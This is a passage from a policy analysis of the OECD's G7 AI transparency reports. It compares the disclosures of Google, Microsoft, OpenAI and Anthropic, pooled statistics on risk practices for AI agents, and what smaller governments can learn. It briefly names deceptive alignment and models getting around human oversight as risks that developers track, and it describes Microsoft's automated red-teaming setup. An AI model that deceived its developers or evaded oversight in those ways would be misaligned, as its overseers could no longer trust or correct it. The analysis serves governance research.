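OpenAI gave much more detail about benefits. One of its longest answers describes projects that use its models in poorer countries, including a farming assistant in 12 Indian states and a learning app on trial in ten Kenyan schools. However, its report includes no scores from tests of whether the model behind the learning app could help someone build a weapon.

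### Google and Microsoft

Google (2025) is 28 pages long. Its first 14 answers cover risk identification and most of the questions on managing risk, and none of them merely refers the reader to another document. Much of the material on severe risks comes from the Frontier Safety Framework, a policy Google had already published.

In those answers, Google explains its safety framework well enough for a newcomer to understand its logic without reading the framework itself. The framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless Google takes further precautions. Some levels concern misuse by people, and others concern deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. Google tests its models at intervals and sets an alert threshold below each level, so that a test should trigger an alert before a model reaches the level.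 If models improve faster than expected, Google may test more often or change the threshold. Google does not state any of the thresholds in its answers or say how close any model has come to one.

Other answers also overlap with Google's own reporting. In a February 2025 responsibility report, Google (2025) lists the Frontier Model Forum, the Partnership on AI, the World Economic Forum, MLCommons and Thorn as partners. It names all five again in its answer to the OECD on technical standards.

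The most informative passage in these answers is about outside testing of Gemini 1.5. Independent groups, including a government body, designed their own tests. Some worked full time and others one or two days a week, and their methods included probing the model by hand and building automated tests. These details show more about how seriously Google takes outside testing than a ticked box would. But Google does not name the groups or give their findings, and Gemini 1.5 was no longer its leading model.

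On 9 April 2025, nine days before the date on Google's report, Fortune (2025) reported that Google's leading model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no model card, which is Google's name for a system card. Fortune described this as an apparent violation of the company's promises, and noted that Google had committed to the G7 code, which calls for public reports on capabilities and limitations. The case shows a weakness in the questionnaire. It covers how a company's documents reflect new releases in general, but it does not ask for a list of the models on the market with a link to each one's safety document, which would have shown that the card was missing.

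Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is the longest report, but it shows signs of careless editing. One paragraph appears twice in the first answer, and the report refers readers to a "Section 5D", although section 5 of the questionnaire has only questions 5a and 5b. Microsoft may have adapted text from another document or from an earlier draft of the form.

On severe risks, Microsoft restates its Frontier Governance Framework. Under the framework, the company tracks whether a model could substantially help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with highly destructive cyberattacks, or do expert-level work, including AI research, on its own. Models with low or medium risk can be deployed with suitable safeguards, while those with high or critical risk first need further review and stronger protections.

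Microsoft's account of automated testing is the most detailed description of a method in these answers. One AI model plays a hostile user and talks to the system under test, and another judges each conversation according to instructions written by human experts. Microsoft compares a set of these judgments with human ones and adjusts the instructions where the two disagree. In 2024 it extended the tests to election information and to the copying of protected material such as song lyrics and news.

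An official setting up a testing team could borrow from this, but Microsoft does not give the failure rates the method produced. The figures in its answer on testing show the popularity of its free red-teaming software, which had more than 2,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub.

In its answer to question 1e, about measures of risk and their caveats, Microsoft warns that scientifically valid ways to evaluate generative AI are only beginning to develop, and that many popular benchmarks translate poorly to real use. The warning is useful to officials who read system cards, and Microsoft deserves credit for applying it to its own tests. These officials could also read the company's yearly reports on responsible AI. In the *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), Microsoft promises to keep sharing what it learns, both in these reports and "in other public settings".

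### Whether it helps to have everything in one place

Supporters of the framework can reasonably argue that a report is useful even if everything in it was already public. Companies spread their safety material across system cards, policies, blog posts and terms of service, and an official who doesn't follow the industry may be unaware of much of it. A report that presents the material in the same order for every company can save that official a lot of time.

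OpenAI's report supports this reply. It lists links to 12 system cards and addenda, from the image generator DALL-E 2 to GPT-4.5, and summarises the company's policies on security, incidents, privacy and copyright. A newcomer could read it in an afternoon and get a fair overview, but would probably need several days to find the same documents without it.

Anthropic's report is a harder test because it is almost purely an index. The Hub it points to already had its own headings, and Anthropic now labels them by commitment. Most of the pointers lead to the Hub page *Voluntary Commitments*, where Anthropic marks sections that relate to the G7 code, at least in the version online in July 2026. An official who starts there gets the same order as in the report, along with the actual text.

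The index is also slow to use. In question 1e, the OECD asks, among other things, whether the company rewards people who report flaws. Anthropic refers readers to the Hub's section on post-deployment monitoring. In a PDF version of that material, Anthropic describes a public form for reporting security vulnerabilities and a private bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding flaws. This description answers the question about rewards and would have fitted easily into the OECD's form.

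The main drawback is that the reports are harder to compare. An official reading the four side by side can see how Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each describe a dangerous capability, but Anthropic's report gives only the name of a web page. It never uses the word "biological", although biological weapons are a central concern of Anthropic's safety framework.

Yet the common questions made the companies easier to compare where Anthropic did write an answer. On question 3a, Anthropic states that it publishes a system card or an addendum "with each model release". OpenAI states that it "typically" publishes system cards for significant releases that advance the frontier or bring new risks. Anthropic's promise is stronger, because OpenAI's wording would allow it to release a model without a card if it considered the model unremarkable. An official could easily miss this difference when reading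 each company's website separately, and a regulator might ask OpenAI about it.

The reports also preserve companies' answers as they were submitted. In April 2025, Microsoft wrote that if it identified a risk it could not sufficiently reduce, it would pause development and deployment until it could. Microsoft can revise its framework, but the OECD still publishes the 2025 answer, so anyone can compare it with the current framework.

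Anthropic's report contains no such sentence. It refers readers to the Responsible Scaling Policy, which has since changed considerably. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists six revisions after the date of the report, the latest on 8 July 2026. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a review of AI companies by an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, describes version 3.0 of February 2026 as a "walk-back on pause commitments" and urges Anthropic to reverse it. A reader who followed the reference that summer would have found a different policy from the one in force when Anthropic answered the OECD.

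Anthropic deserves some credit for keeping a dated changelog, which lets a determined reader find the revisions. A reference to the current policy may be more useful than an old summary to a customer, but not to a government that wants to hold the company to its earlier commitments.

### The safety frameworks behind the reports

If a company answers a question by pointing to its safety framework, officials can learn no more from that answer than from the framework itself.

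The quality of developers' frameworks was low in late 2025, at least by a demanding standard. In December, researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk, assessed twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. One of the most common gaps was the lack of a numerical limit on how much risk the company would tolerate. The percentages reflect SaferAI's own choice of criteria. A company may also do more than it writes down, but an official who follows a report's reference to a framework can read only what is written there.

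By July 2026 the frameworks had improved. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller versions, but that these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. The institute praised Anthropic for a comparatively detailed framework with commitments to outside audits, and advised it to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. The institute's method differs from SaferAI's, so its review does not show how much SaferAI's scores would have risen.

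Two of the companies on that list, Meta and xAI, have never submitted a report to the OECD, but officials can still read their safety frameworks. If a developer's OECD report covers severe risks only by referring to its published framework, officials learn no more about those risks than if the developer had not reported at all.

The Future of Life Institute also links the fuller frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. Anthropic's Hub fits that explanation, since it now describes a separate compliance framework for SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, alongside the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The references in Anthropic's 2025 report lead to more material than they once did, partly because of this law.

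### What version 2.0 makes harder to avoid

These findings apply to the first round only. Version 2.0 makes it harder to answer with nothing but a pointer.

The tick-boxes make the biggest difference. In 2025, Anthropic could answer the question on testing by naming a web page. Now a company has to tick the box for each kind of testing or leave it blank, so even a company reluctant to write for the OECD would give answers that officials can compare.

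Readers will learn very little about the four frontier developers from some of the boxes. One box in the OECD's first question is for companies that define extra safety measures for specific dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. All four had published such policies before the first round, so all four could tick it. Their policies differ in where they set thresholds and in what the company does when a model reaches one.

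Those details belong in the open questions, where a company can still paste a link and the OECD won't send the answer back. Some questions also let a company skip the set options. On security during testing, for example, it may describe its approach in general terms under "other".

Question 2.A, on the decision to deploy a model, is the best opportunity for the reports to go beyond the frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found that some frameworks lack clear decision authority, and a developer with such a framework could not answer the question properly just by linking to it.

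## What the pooled reports show about risk practices

Counting practices across all the reports can show whether a company's practices are common or rare, which a single report can't. An official could learn how many organisations bring in outside testers, whether small firms manage risk differently from large ones, and which safeguards hardly anyone uses. Gathering this from dozens of company websites would take weeks, so a common questionnaire is most likely to add something new through its pooled findings.

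### The OECD's analysis of the first 20 reports

The OECD published its first pooled analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), on 25 September 2025. The paper presents "preliminary insights" from 20 organisations. The OECD has since stated that it analyses all 25 first-round reports, but five of those reports came out after the paper, later in 2025. The findings therefore leave out Amazon, one of the largest AI companies in the round.

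Companies answered version 1 mostly in their own words, so anyone pooling the answers has to decide which descriptions count as the same practice. The table gives the findings most relevant to risk, taken from *G7 AI transparency reporting*, an OECD summary of the paper.

| Subject | Finding from the 20 reports |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Organisations combine measurements with expert judgment. Larger technology firms tend to focus on risks to society as a whole and have more advanced evaluation methods |
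| Testing | Many use red teaming and AI-assisted tools. Developers of highly capable models have set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards |
| Safeguards | Organisations combine several layers, such as secure test environments, gradual release, filtered training data and moderated outputs |
| Informing others | Companies with consumer products publish system cards or similar reports, while those that sell to businesses disclose information mainly in contracts |
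| Incidents | Organisations have response plans, work with others in the industry and show more willingness to share lessons from failures |
| AI-generated content | Most tell users when AI is involved. Larger firms are piloting watermarks and similar technical marks, but adoption is limited |
| Standards | Approaches to classifying risk align with frameworks such as the OECD AI Principles and the EU AI Act |

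The finding on AI-generated content is probably the most useful to a government. It suggests that compulsory watermarks would require most companies to do something they don't yet do, whereas a rule on notices to users would mostly confirm existing practice. The finding is also fairly credible, because companies write these reports to look good and have little reason to understate what they do. For the same reason, gaps in the pooled reports deserve more trust than strengths. However, the 20 organizations included telecoms operators, a consultancy and a school, some of which may produce little AI-generated content that needs a watermark.

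The difference between large and small firms is harder to interpret. Smaller developers concentrate on specific risks and inform their clients through contracts, according to MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025). Larger firms may be better at managing risk, but they also face different risks. A school, for example, has little reason to study whether its chatbot could destabilise society. Some larger firms also write much longer reports, such as Microsoft's 60-page one, and so have more room to mention their evaluation methods.

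A similar gap appears in company annual reports, which aren't responses to the OECD questionnaire. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski, 2026) used large language models to classify 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies listed in the United Kingdom. Companies on AIM, the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller firms, disclosed AI risks at far lower rates than companies on the Main Market. This doesn't show whether smaller firms also do less about AI risk. They may disclose more in client contracts, which an outside government can't read.

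The finding on incidents is about willingness and procedures. A company can have an excellent response plan and never tell the public about an incident. Jaworski found that only seven of the 9,821 annual reports in the collection disclosed a harm from AI. Annual reports are not where companies would usually list incidents, but such a low number still suggests that they rarely volunteer this information. A government that wants to know what has gone wrong would need figures on actual incidents, which the OECD does not ask for.

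Alignment with the OECD AI Principles is weak evidence of how a company manages risk, because the principles are broad enough to fit many different approaches. Version 2.0 will produce more exact counts of the standards organisations use, but they can tick "ISO/IEC standards" for either ISO/IEC 27001, which covers information security in general, or ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the management of AI. The count for that box will therefore not distinguish organisations that follow an AI management standard from those that follow only a general security standard.

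The OECD's summary is also vague about numbers, using words such as "many" and "most" instead of counts. "Most" of 20 organisations could be 11 or 19. Several findings describe trends. The summary describes investment in AI safety as "growing" and governance efforts as "expanding", and the press release (OECD, 2025) refers to "increasingly sophisticated methods". One round of reports can't establish these trends, because there was no earlier round to compare it with. Individual companies may well have described their own programmes as growing, but those are the companies' own claims, and few companies would write the opposite.

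Reports from twenty volunteers also can't show the summary's boldest claim, that "transparency is becoming a norm, not an exception". Jaworski's data include companies whether or not they want to discuss AI. In those data, 41.2% of annual reports for 2025 mention AI as a risk, up from 2.8% in 2020, but most still do not.

### AI agents in the second-round reports

The analyses of the second round include figures. The OECD published a blog post on 23 November 2026 about who was reporting and how they managed risk, and Russo and Choi published one on AI agents on 1 December. Both posts cover the 31 reports submitted between June and September and carry a disclaimer that the opinions are the authors' and not necessarily the OECD's.

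The table lists the figures on agents next to the questions they most likely come from. The last column is inferred from the wording of the questionnaire.

| Finding | Organisations | Share | Likely source in version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build or deploy AI agents | 26 of 31 | 84% | Question 14, yes or no |
| Report specific practices for identifying agents' risks | 20 of 26 | 77% | A tick-box in question 2 |
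| Describe how agents fit into risk management from design to operation | 16 of 26 | 62% | Question 7A, free text |
| Assess the whole system and not just the model | 8 of 26 | 31% | Free text, since no box matches |

The figure of 26 covers very different activities. In question 14, the OECD describes agentic systems as ones that can "autonomously plan/act or use tools". Because of the "or", a chatbot that looks up an order in a database could arguably count. Russo and Choi found reports ranging from a handful of internal research agents to agentic features in thousands of product releases. So the figure shows that agents are common among the reporters, but not how much the agents are allowed to do.

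The last row of the table matters most for safety, because a model that behaves well in a chat window can still cause damage once someone connects it to a payroll system and an email account. Tests of the model alone would miss this. The eight organisations also look at the tools an agent can use, the data and memory it can reach, the systems it connects to and the workflow around it. Their methods include architecture reviews and threat modelling for the whole system, which means working out in advance how someone could abuse it or how it could fail. An official could turn this list into questions for a supplier.

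The fall from 77% to 31% probably overstates how many organisations identify agents' risks but skip the harder task of assessing the whole system. Version 2.0 has a box for practices that identify agents' risks, so every organisation that read question 2 was reminded of them. Because ticking a box is so easy, the 77% is more likely to be too high than too low. There is no box for assessing the whole system. The 31% counts only the eight organisations that happened to write about it, and others may do it without mentioning it, so that figure is more likely to be too low.

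The totals don't show how many organisations combine these practices, either. Of the 26 organisations, 20 report a way to identify agents' risks and 16 report including agents in their wider risk management, so between 10 and 16 report both. The overlap matters because an organisation that identifies a risk but has no process for dealing with it is not much safer. The OECD has each organisation's answers and could publish the combined counts.

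### What 20 out of 26 supports

About three quarters of the organisations that have AI agents and chose to report by September 2026 say they have a specific practice for identifying the agents' risks.

Of the 26 reporting organisations with agents, 20 (77%) have such a practice, but the share among all organisations with agents may differ. Even if the 26 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 58% to 89%. They are also volunteers, and the interval doesn't correct for that. If only 100 organisations in the world had agents, and 30% of the 74 that didn't report had the practice, the true share would be about 42%.

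The 30% figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one. The bias probably runs in this direction, because an organisation with no practices to report has little reason to volunteer. Some of the reporting organisations work on AI governance professionally. The consultancy Data Privacy and AI, for example, advises clients on it, so it would be surprising if it had few practices to report.

The quality of the practices is a separate question. Jaworski separated annual reports that merely mention AI risk from those that discuss it substantively. In 2025, 41.2% of the reports mentioned it, but only 4.3% did so substantively, about a tenth of those that mentioned it. The labels are rough, since they agreed only moderately with human judgments on a test set of 474 passages. Applying the ratio to the 20 organisations would also be unfair, because they were answering a direct question and the box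 on agents asks them to specify what they do. Grading the 20 explanations in that box as Jaworski graded the annual reports would take a day or two and would be more useful than the percentage.

The 26 organisations are also not fully separate cases, because many companies build their agents on models from the same few suppliers. In Jaworski's study, companies that named an AI supplier mostly named one of a small group led by Microsoft. If ten deployers rely on one supplier's safeguards, a flaw in those safeguards affects all ten, however many practices each reports. Version 2.0 could reveal some of this dependence, because organisations can tick a box to report that they delegate cybersecurity responsibilities by contract to the companies that provide their models or infrastructure. Governments could count these answers, by supplier where organisations name one, to see where a single failure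 could spread.

### The same figures for frontier developers only

Each of the 26 organisations contributes about four percentage points to the result, whether it is OpenAI or a firm with fewer than ten employees. Equal weighting is reasonable for studying how organisations in general govern agents, but a government worried about frontier models wants to know about the four frontier developers, which all offer AI agents and are presumably among the 26.

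The pooled counts give no indication of the answer for these four organisations. The table shows what the results for the other 22 would be under different assumptions.

| Frontier developers with the practice | Other organisations, if 20 of 26 identify agents' risks | Other organisations, if 8 of 26 assess the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| None of 4 | 20 of 22 (91%) | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| 2 of 4 | 18 of 22 (82%) | 6 of 22 (27%) |
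| All 4 | 16 of 22 (73%) | 4 of 22 (18%) |

Every row is consistent with the published totals. The top row is hard to believe for companies with large safety teams, but that judgment is based on general knowledge of the companies, not the pooled figures. With only four companies, each one moves the result by 25 percentage points, so it would be better to name them than to report percentages. The reports are public, so an official who wants to know which frontier developers assess the whole system can look up four answers to question 7A and a few others.

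Pooled results from the first round can be misleading. All four frontier developers, the companies for which limits on dangerous capabilities matter most, had published capability thresholds by then. If none of the other 16 organisations had set any, the pooled result would have been 4 out of 20, and journalists could have reported that only one in five AI organisations sets such limits.

The count in this example also depends on how one treats links. Counting only what is written in the form gives three out of four, because Anthropic only named its safety framework. The effect is larger for testing. None of Anthropic's answers describes how the company does red teaming, so a strict count would record no information on the subject from a leading developer of AI models, while a count that included the linked documents would record some. Any count based on version 1 therefore needs a stated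 rule for answers that only point elsewhere.

According to the OECD's summary, "a small number" of the 20 organisations were exploring security concerns related to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. This finding may be almost entirely about frontier developers. OpenAI is probably one of the organisations, since it cites its own blog post on the subject. But the pool included only four frontier developers, so "a small number" could mean that nearly all of them were working on the problem or that OpenAI was almost alone. Naming the organisations would have shown which was true, and the difference matters to a government deciding how worried to be.

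### Change between the two rounds

Governments would learn a good deal by tracking whether risk practices improve. The two reporting rounds can't show this directly, because the participating organisations and the questions both changed.

Only 14 of the 31 organisations in the 2026 posts were among the 20 in the 2025 paper. The other 17 are Hitachi and Infosys, which reported too late for the paper, and 15 newcomers. This change in membership can by itself shift the share of organisations that report a practice. For example, if nine in ten large firms and four in ten small firms use outside testers, then 13 firms in a group of 10 large and 10 small would use them, or 65%. Adding 10 more small firms would make it 17 of 30, or 57%, without any firm changing its practices. Since many of the newcomers appear to be small, the second round could look worse than the first even if every returning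 company had improved.

The new format may, however, increase the number of practices reported even where nothing has changed. In version 1, an organisation had to think of a practice to mention it, while in version 2.0 it selects the ones that apply from a list. If a company did not mention independent red teaming in 2025 but ticked the box in 2026, the two answers don't show whether it hired outside testers in between or had used them all along.

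Some questions did survive almost intact, and they are the best place to look for change.

| Subject | Version 1 | Version 2.0 | Basis for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training staff in risk management | 4b | 22 | Same question |
| Keeping records of how the organisation handles incidents | 4d | 23 | Same question |
| Using international standards for risk management | 4h | 25 | Same question, now with a list of standards |
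| Labels and watermarks for AI-generated content | 5b | 27 | Same opening question, now with a list of methods |
| Testing before release | 1c | 2 | Weak: a description became a list of boxes |
| AI agents | None | 14 | None |

Organisations that volunteer for the scheme will nearly always answer yes on staff training, incident records and standards. If almost all of them said yes in 2025, the 2026 answers can show little improvement. Labels and watermarks are more promising for measuring change, because the 2025 paper found limited use of the technical methods. Version 2.0 has separate boxes for visible labels and hidden marks. An analyst could reread the 2025 answers, note which organisations described hidden marks, and check whether more of the 2025 participants report them now.

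The last row means that the figures on agents have no baseline. The 26 organisations with agents are probably an increase on 2025, given how quickly companies have adopted agents, but the reports don't include the data to confirm it. The 2026 figures can serve as a baseline for later rounds if the OECD keeps the questions the same.

A better measurement of change requires a single kind of document that companies publish every year and a single method of classifying it, as in Jaworski's study. The rise it found, from 2.8% to 41.2%, is still a rise in what companies write, and some of it may reflect investors' interest in AI more than any change in how companies handle risk.

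### What the returning organisations could reveal

An analyst can remove the effect of newcomers by looking only at the 16 organisations that reported both times. With so few, a list would again be more useful than a percentage. Suppose that 6 of the 16 reported outside testing in 2025 and 9 reported it in 2026. Three organisations may have started, or five may have started while two stopped. A government would particularly want to know about the two that stopped, which it could not learn from the totals.

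The group of returning organisations is also biased. Six of the 20 organisations in the 2025 paper have not reported again, and a company whose practices had weakened would have a reason not to report. Improvement among the returning organisations would therefore not prove improvement among all 20.

How much a comparison reveals also depends on the company's first report. Anthropic's 2025 report is a weak baseline because it mostly refers to other pages, so most of the boxes ticked in its 2026 report would be its first direct answers to the OECD. However, Anthropic did answer the staff training question directly in 2025. That question is the same in version 2.0, so a reader can check whether the company still reports teaching all staff about its safety framework.

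OpenAI provided more detail, including the capability levels at which it requires safeguards. Question 1A in version 2.0 covers the same topic, so comparing the two answers should show any change in the levels or in what they trigger. A comparison should also show whether Microsoft's 2026 report keeps its 2025 commitment to pause development and deployment over a risk it can't sufficiently reduce. If the commitment is missing, an official can ask the company about that specific omission.

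The OECD could save readers this work by including in its next analysis a table of the practices that each returning organisation has added, dropped or changed. Companies that object to rankings might dislike the table, but it would have no scores and would use only what companies had already published under their own names.

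## What a government without a frontier developer can learn

Suppose an official in Cambodia has to brief a minister on frontier AI. Cambodia belongs to the Friends Group but has no frontier developer, so the official has little power to make an AI company answer anything. The minister has six questions:

1. How capable are current models?
2. What is coming next?
3. What did tests for dangerous capabilities find?
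4. What incidents occurred?
5. How well do companies protect their model weights?
6. Who is responsible inside the company?

The OECD reports are free to read, but so are system cards and a growing number of documents that companies publish because of laws elsewhere. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, as Anthropic explains in presenting its own. The EU code of practice involves a public summary of a similar framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses both the California law and the EU code. Cambodia has no rights under either set of rules, but its officials can read whatever companies publish because of them.

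Anthropic also issues risk reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the first, Anthropic assesses how much catastrophic risk its AI systems pose, given their capabilities and the company's safeguards.

The table compares these sources with the OECD framework. Its second column draws on the frontier developers' 2025 reports and the questions in version 2.0.

| Question | OECD framework | Best other public source | Missing from both |
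|---|---|---|---|
| Current capabilities | Links to system cards, and examples from older models | System cards for the newest models | The upper limit of what a model can do |
| What is coming next | No forecasts and no unreleased models | Anthropic's risk reports | Release dates, and a full picture across companies |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Test methods, but few findings | System cards, read alongside the risk tiers in OpenAI's framework | Sensitive details, and reliable tests for some risks |
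| Incidents | Procedures for handling them | The OECD's separate incident monitor | Near misses, and incidents that companies report only to regulators |
| Protection of model weights | Lists of security measures | OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's risk reports | Which attackers the measures would stop |
| Responsibility | Who decides on a release and who is accountable | OpenAI's framework, which names legal entities and boards | How often those in charge have stopped a release |

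The OECD framework is the best source for none of the first five questions. It comes close on the sixth.

### Capabilities and test results

System cards are a better source on capabilities because developers publish them with the models. Anthropic (2025) referred readers to the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI took its testing examples from GPT-4o and o1. Version 2.0 includes a request for links to public documents, so a second-round report should at least direct the official to newer cards.

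The official then has to interpret the cards. OpenAI's newer framework helps because it has tiers that a minister can understand, whereas OpenAI's 2025 answer on classifying risks named capability levels without describing what a model at each level can do.

| Tier | Hacking | Biological and chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help comparable to public resources, or material help with known methods of attack | Little advantage over a search engine, or minor help for experts |
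| 2 | Lets small groups attack on a larger scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Meaningful help for people with basic technical training to create known threats |
| 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |

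A country whose banks and hospitals have only average defences should worry about a model in the second hacking tier. OpenAI counts more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident as severe harm. It uses these thresholds to decide which risks its framework covers, not how much risk it will accept.

Test results can understate or overstate how dangerous a model is. OpenAI treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to get dangerous work out of it. But it has also classified models as above a threshold because it couldn't rule out that they had reached it. The official shouldn't tell the minister that such a model has been proven dangerous, or that a model below the threshold is safe.

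For some risks, little public information exists anywhere. OpenAI states that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Its approach to harmful manipulation, such as election interference, is still exploratory, and it expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand. A government preparing for an election therefore can't expect to learn much about manipulation from a system card.

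Two questions in version 2.0 of the OECD form could give a government without a frontier developer information that is hard to find elsewhere. In question 2, the OECD asks whether organisations test their systems across languages and cultures, including with local partners for under-represented languages, and leaves space for details. Safeguards that work in English may work less well in Khmer, so a developer that named the languages it had tested would give dozens of governments information they need, at almost no risk to itself. In question 20, the OECD asks whether companies publish statistics on how people use their AI, by country and sector, and where to find them.

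### Unreleased models

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic revealed that it had developed a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, then its most powerful named model. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the disclosure came in a 186-page risk report and that Anthropic publishes such reports every three to six months.

This is the kind of early warning a government wants, but neither version of the OECD questionnaire has a question about it. The ban on proprietary information only partly excuses the omission, because Anthropic showed that a company can disclose that a stronger model exists, and discuss its risks, without revealing how to build it. The OECD could add a yes-or-no question asking frontier developers whether they have a model substantially more capable than their best public one.

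A risk report from one company doesn't give a government official a release date or information about its competitors. OpenAI applies its framework to models it has released, but it covers models used internally only in some cases, when the risk is that a model might get around human oversight. A powerful model that OpenAI kept for its own staff might therefore not appear in the documents the official can read.

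### Incidents and the security of model weights

In several places in version 2.0, the OECD asks companies about their procedures for handling incidents, including how they use incident reports, who can submit them, what type of information they share and how they keep records. It doesn't ask what incidents have occurred. OpenAI's framework has the same gap. It describes how staff detect, investigate and fix safety incidents, and how the company reports them to the authorities when a law requires it. The public documents don't show how many such reports OpenAI has made.

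The best public source on AI incidents is another OECD project, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which catalogues them worldwide, largely from press coverage. A guide from Japan's communications ministry lists the monitor as a way to spot common problems and patterns over time. The monitor leaves out incidents that journalists never hear about. The OECD could connect it to the reporting framework by asking each company to comment on the incidents in the monitor that involve its products. Confidentiality would rarely be an obstacle, because the incidents are already public.

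The form is more useful to an official who has an incident to report. Question 3B asks for web addresses or other details on how outsiders can submit reports. Anthropic's website already gives an email address for safety issues, but for a less well-known supplier, the answer could save a ministry some searching.

Version 2.0 has boxes for protecting model weights through restricted access, secure storage, special security hardware, access logs and confidentiality agreements. OpenAI's framework is more specific about some of these protections. Its measures include encryption, approval by several people before anyone gets access, limits on how fast authorised staff can query unreleased models, and screening of employees and contractors. OpenAI also has outside audits and an ISO 27001 information security certificate, which are better evidence than a ticked box because an outsider has checked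 something. A completed OECD form could still add a little, since OpenAI's list omits confidentiality agreements and special hardware.

These disclosures do not show whether OpenAI could protect its model weights from a well-funded intelligence service. An ISO certificate covers a company's system for managing security, and OpenAI does not publish the results of its simulated attacks in the framework. Publishing them would help attackers. An official can therefore tell a minister that the company takes recognised precautions, but not that they are sufficient.

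### Who is responsible

The OECD framework compares best with the alternatives in its coverage of responsibility. In version 2.0, companies have to explain who has the authority to deploy a model, which bodies only advise and which have final accountability. These are facts about an organisation, so they suit a company-wide report and go out of date more slowly than test scores.

OpenAI's framework assigns responsibility by jurisdiction. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance with the California law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for compliance with the EU code. The Irish company's board oversees severe risks "for EU purposes". Material changes to the framework go to that board and to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Although the framework was written for two regulators, it refers readers to an appendix of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework for details of how the company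 decides on releases.

The framework names no entity accountable to Cambodia, or to any other country outside the United States and the EU. An OECD report can't create that accountability, but the OECD could ask companies to name a contact for questions from governments. A small ministry might find a name and an email address more useful than another page on governance committees.

A government can also learn from outside comparisons, which don't depend on whether a company volunteers to report. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares developers' frameworks with the EU code's measures on decisions and responsibilities. It covers non-reporters such as Meta and xAI, as well as the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

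In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, none of which has submitted an OECD report. The institute campaigns on AI risks and its grades reflect its reviewers' judgment, so an official shouldn't treat them as measurements. But the index at least draws attention to companies missing from the OECD's list.

### How old the information is

Anthropic's two OECD reports make a good test of timeliness, because so much happened between them.

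| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Anthropic's first OECD report, which cites the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| April 2026 | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and restricts access to it |
| 28 May 2026 | The OECD opens version 2.0 |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Reporting period of Anthropic's second OECD report |
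| 14 August 2026 | Anthropic reveals a more capable unreleased model |
| 2 October 2026 | Listed publication date of the second report |

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of a leap in its hacking ability, and gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was unsure how much better it was at finding them. A Cambodian official could read that assessment in June, but Anthropic's report on the OECD's site was already a year old when the news broke in April, and mostly pointed to other pages.

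By the listed dates, the OECD published Anthropic's second report almost 18 months after the first and nearly four months after Fable 5 became generally available. The OECD lists 31 reports under 2 October, a date that needs checking. That many organisations are unlikely to have submitted on the same day, and no more than two of the November reports share a date. The OECD most likely published the reports as a batch, though it may have reset the dates when it rebuilt the page.

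The first round supports the batch explanation. The OECD announced 19 reports together in 2025, although its current list dates them individually, from 15 February onwards. The list dates Anthropic's report 15 April, but the original copy is dated 22 April, the day the first reports went online according to CAIDP. For the first round, the "Publication date" column therefore seems to contain at least some submission dates. Delays calculated from that column could be wrong by weeks or months.

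Even with the correction, the framework is too slow. Anthropic probably submitted its second report no earlier than 28 May, when version 2.0 opened. Even if the report went online immediately, the official would have learned about Mythos Preview from the news at least a month earlier. If the batch explanation is right, the OECD also added a delay of about three months, which is hard to justify because it does not review the reports. It could easily fix this by publishing each report on arrival and listing both dates.

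Organizations that report to the OECD can wait a year between reports. That may be often enough for governance information such as who approves releases, which may stay accurate for years. But other public documents follow a faster schedule, even on subjects that change slowly. OpenAI commits to publishing material changes to its framework, with reasons, within 30 days, and it decides at least every six months whether to update the risk report on its most capable models. The OECD's own analysis has also been slow. It planned to publish its findings on the first round in June 2025 but published them in late September.

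### What METR learned from withheld examples

The other public documents are also limited, because companies choose what to leave out. Anthropic redacts parts of its published risk reports, for example to protect details of its training methods and of the organisations it works with. It also aims to have credible outsiders review the reports.

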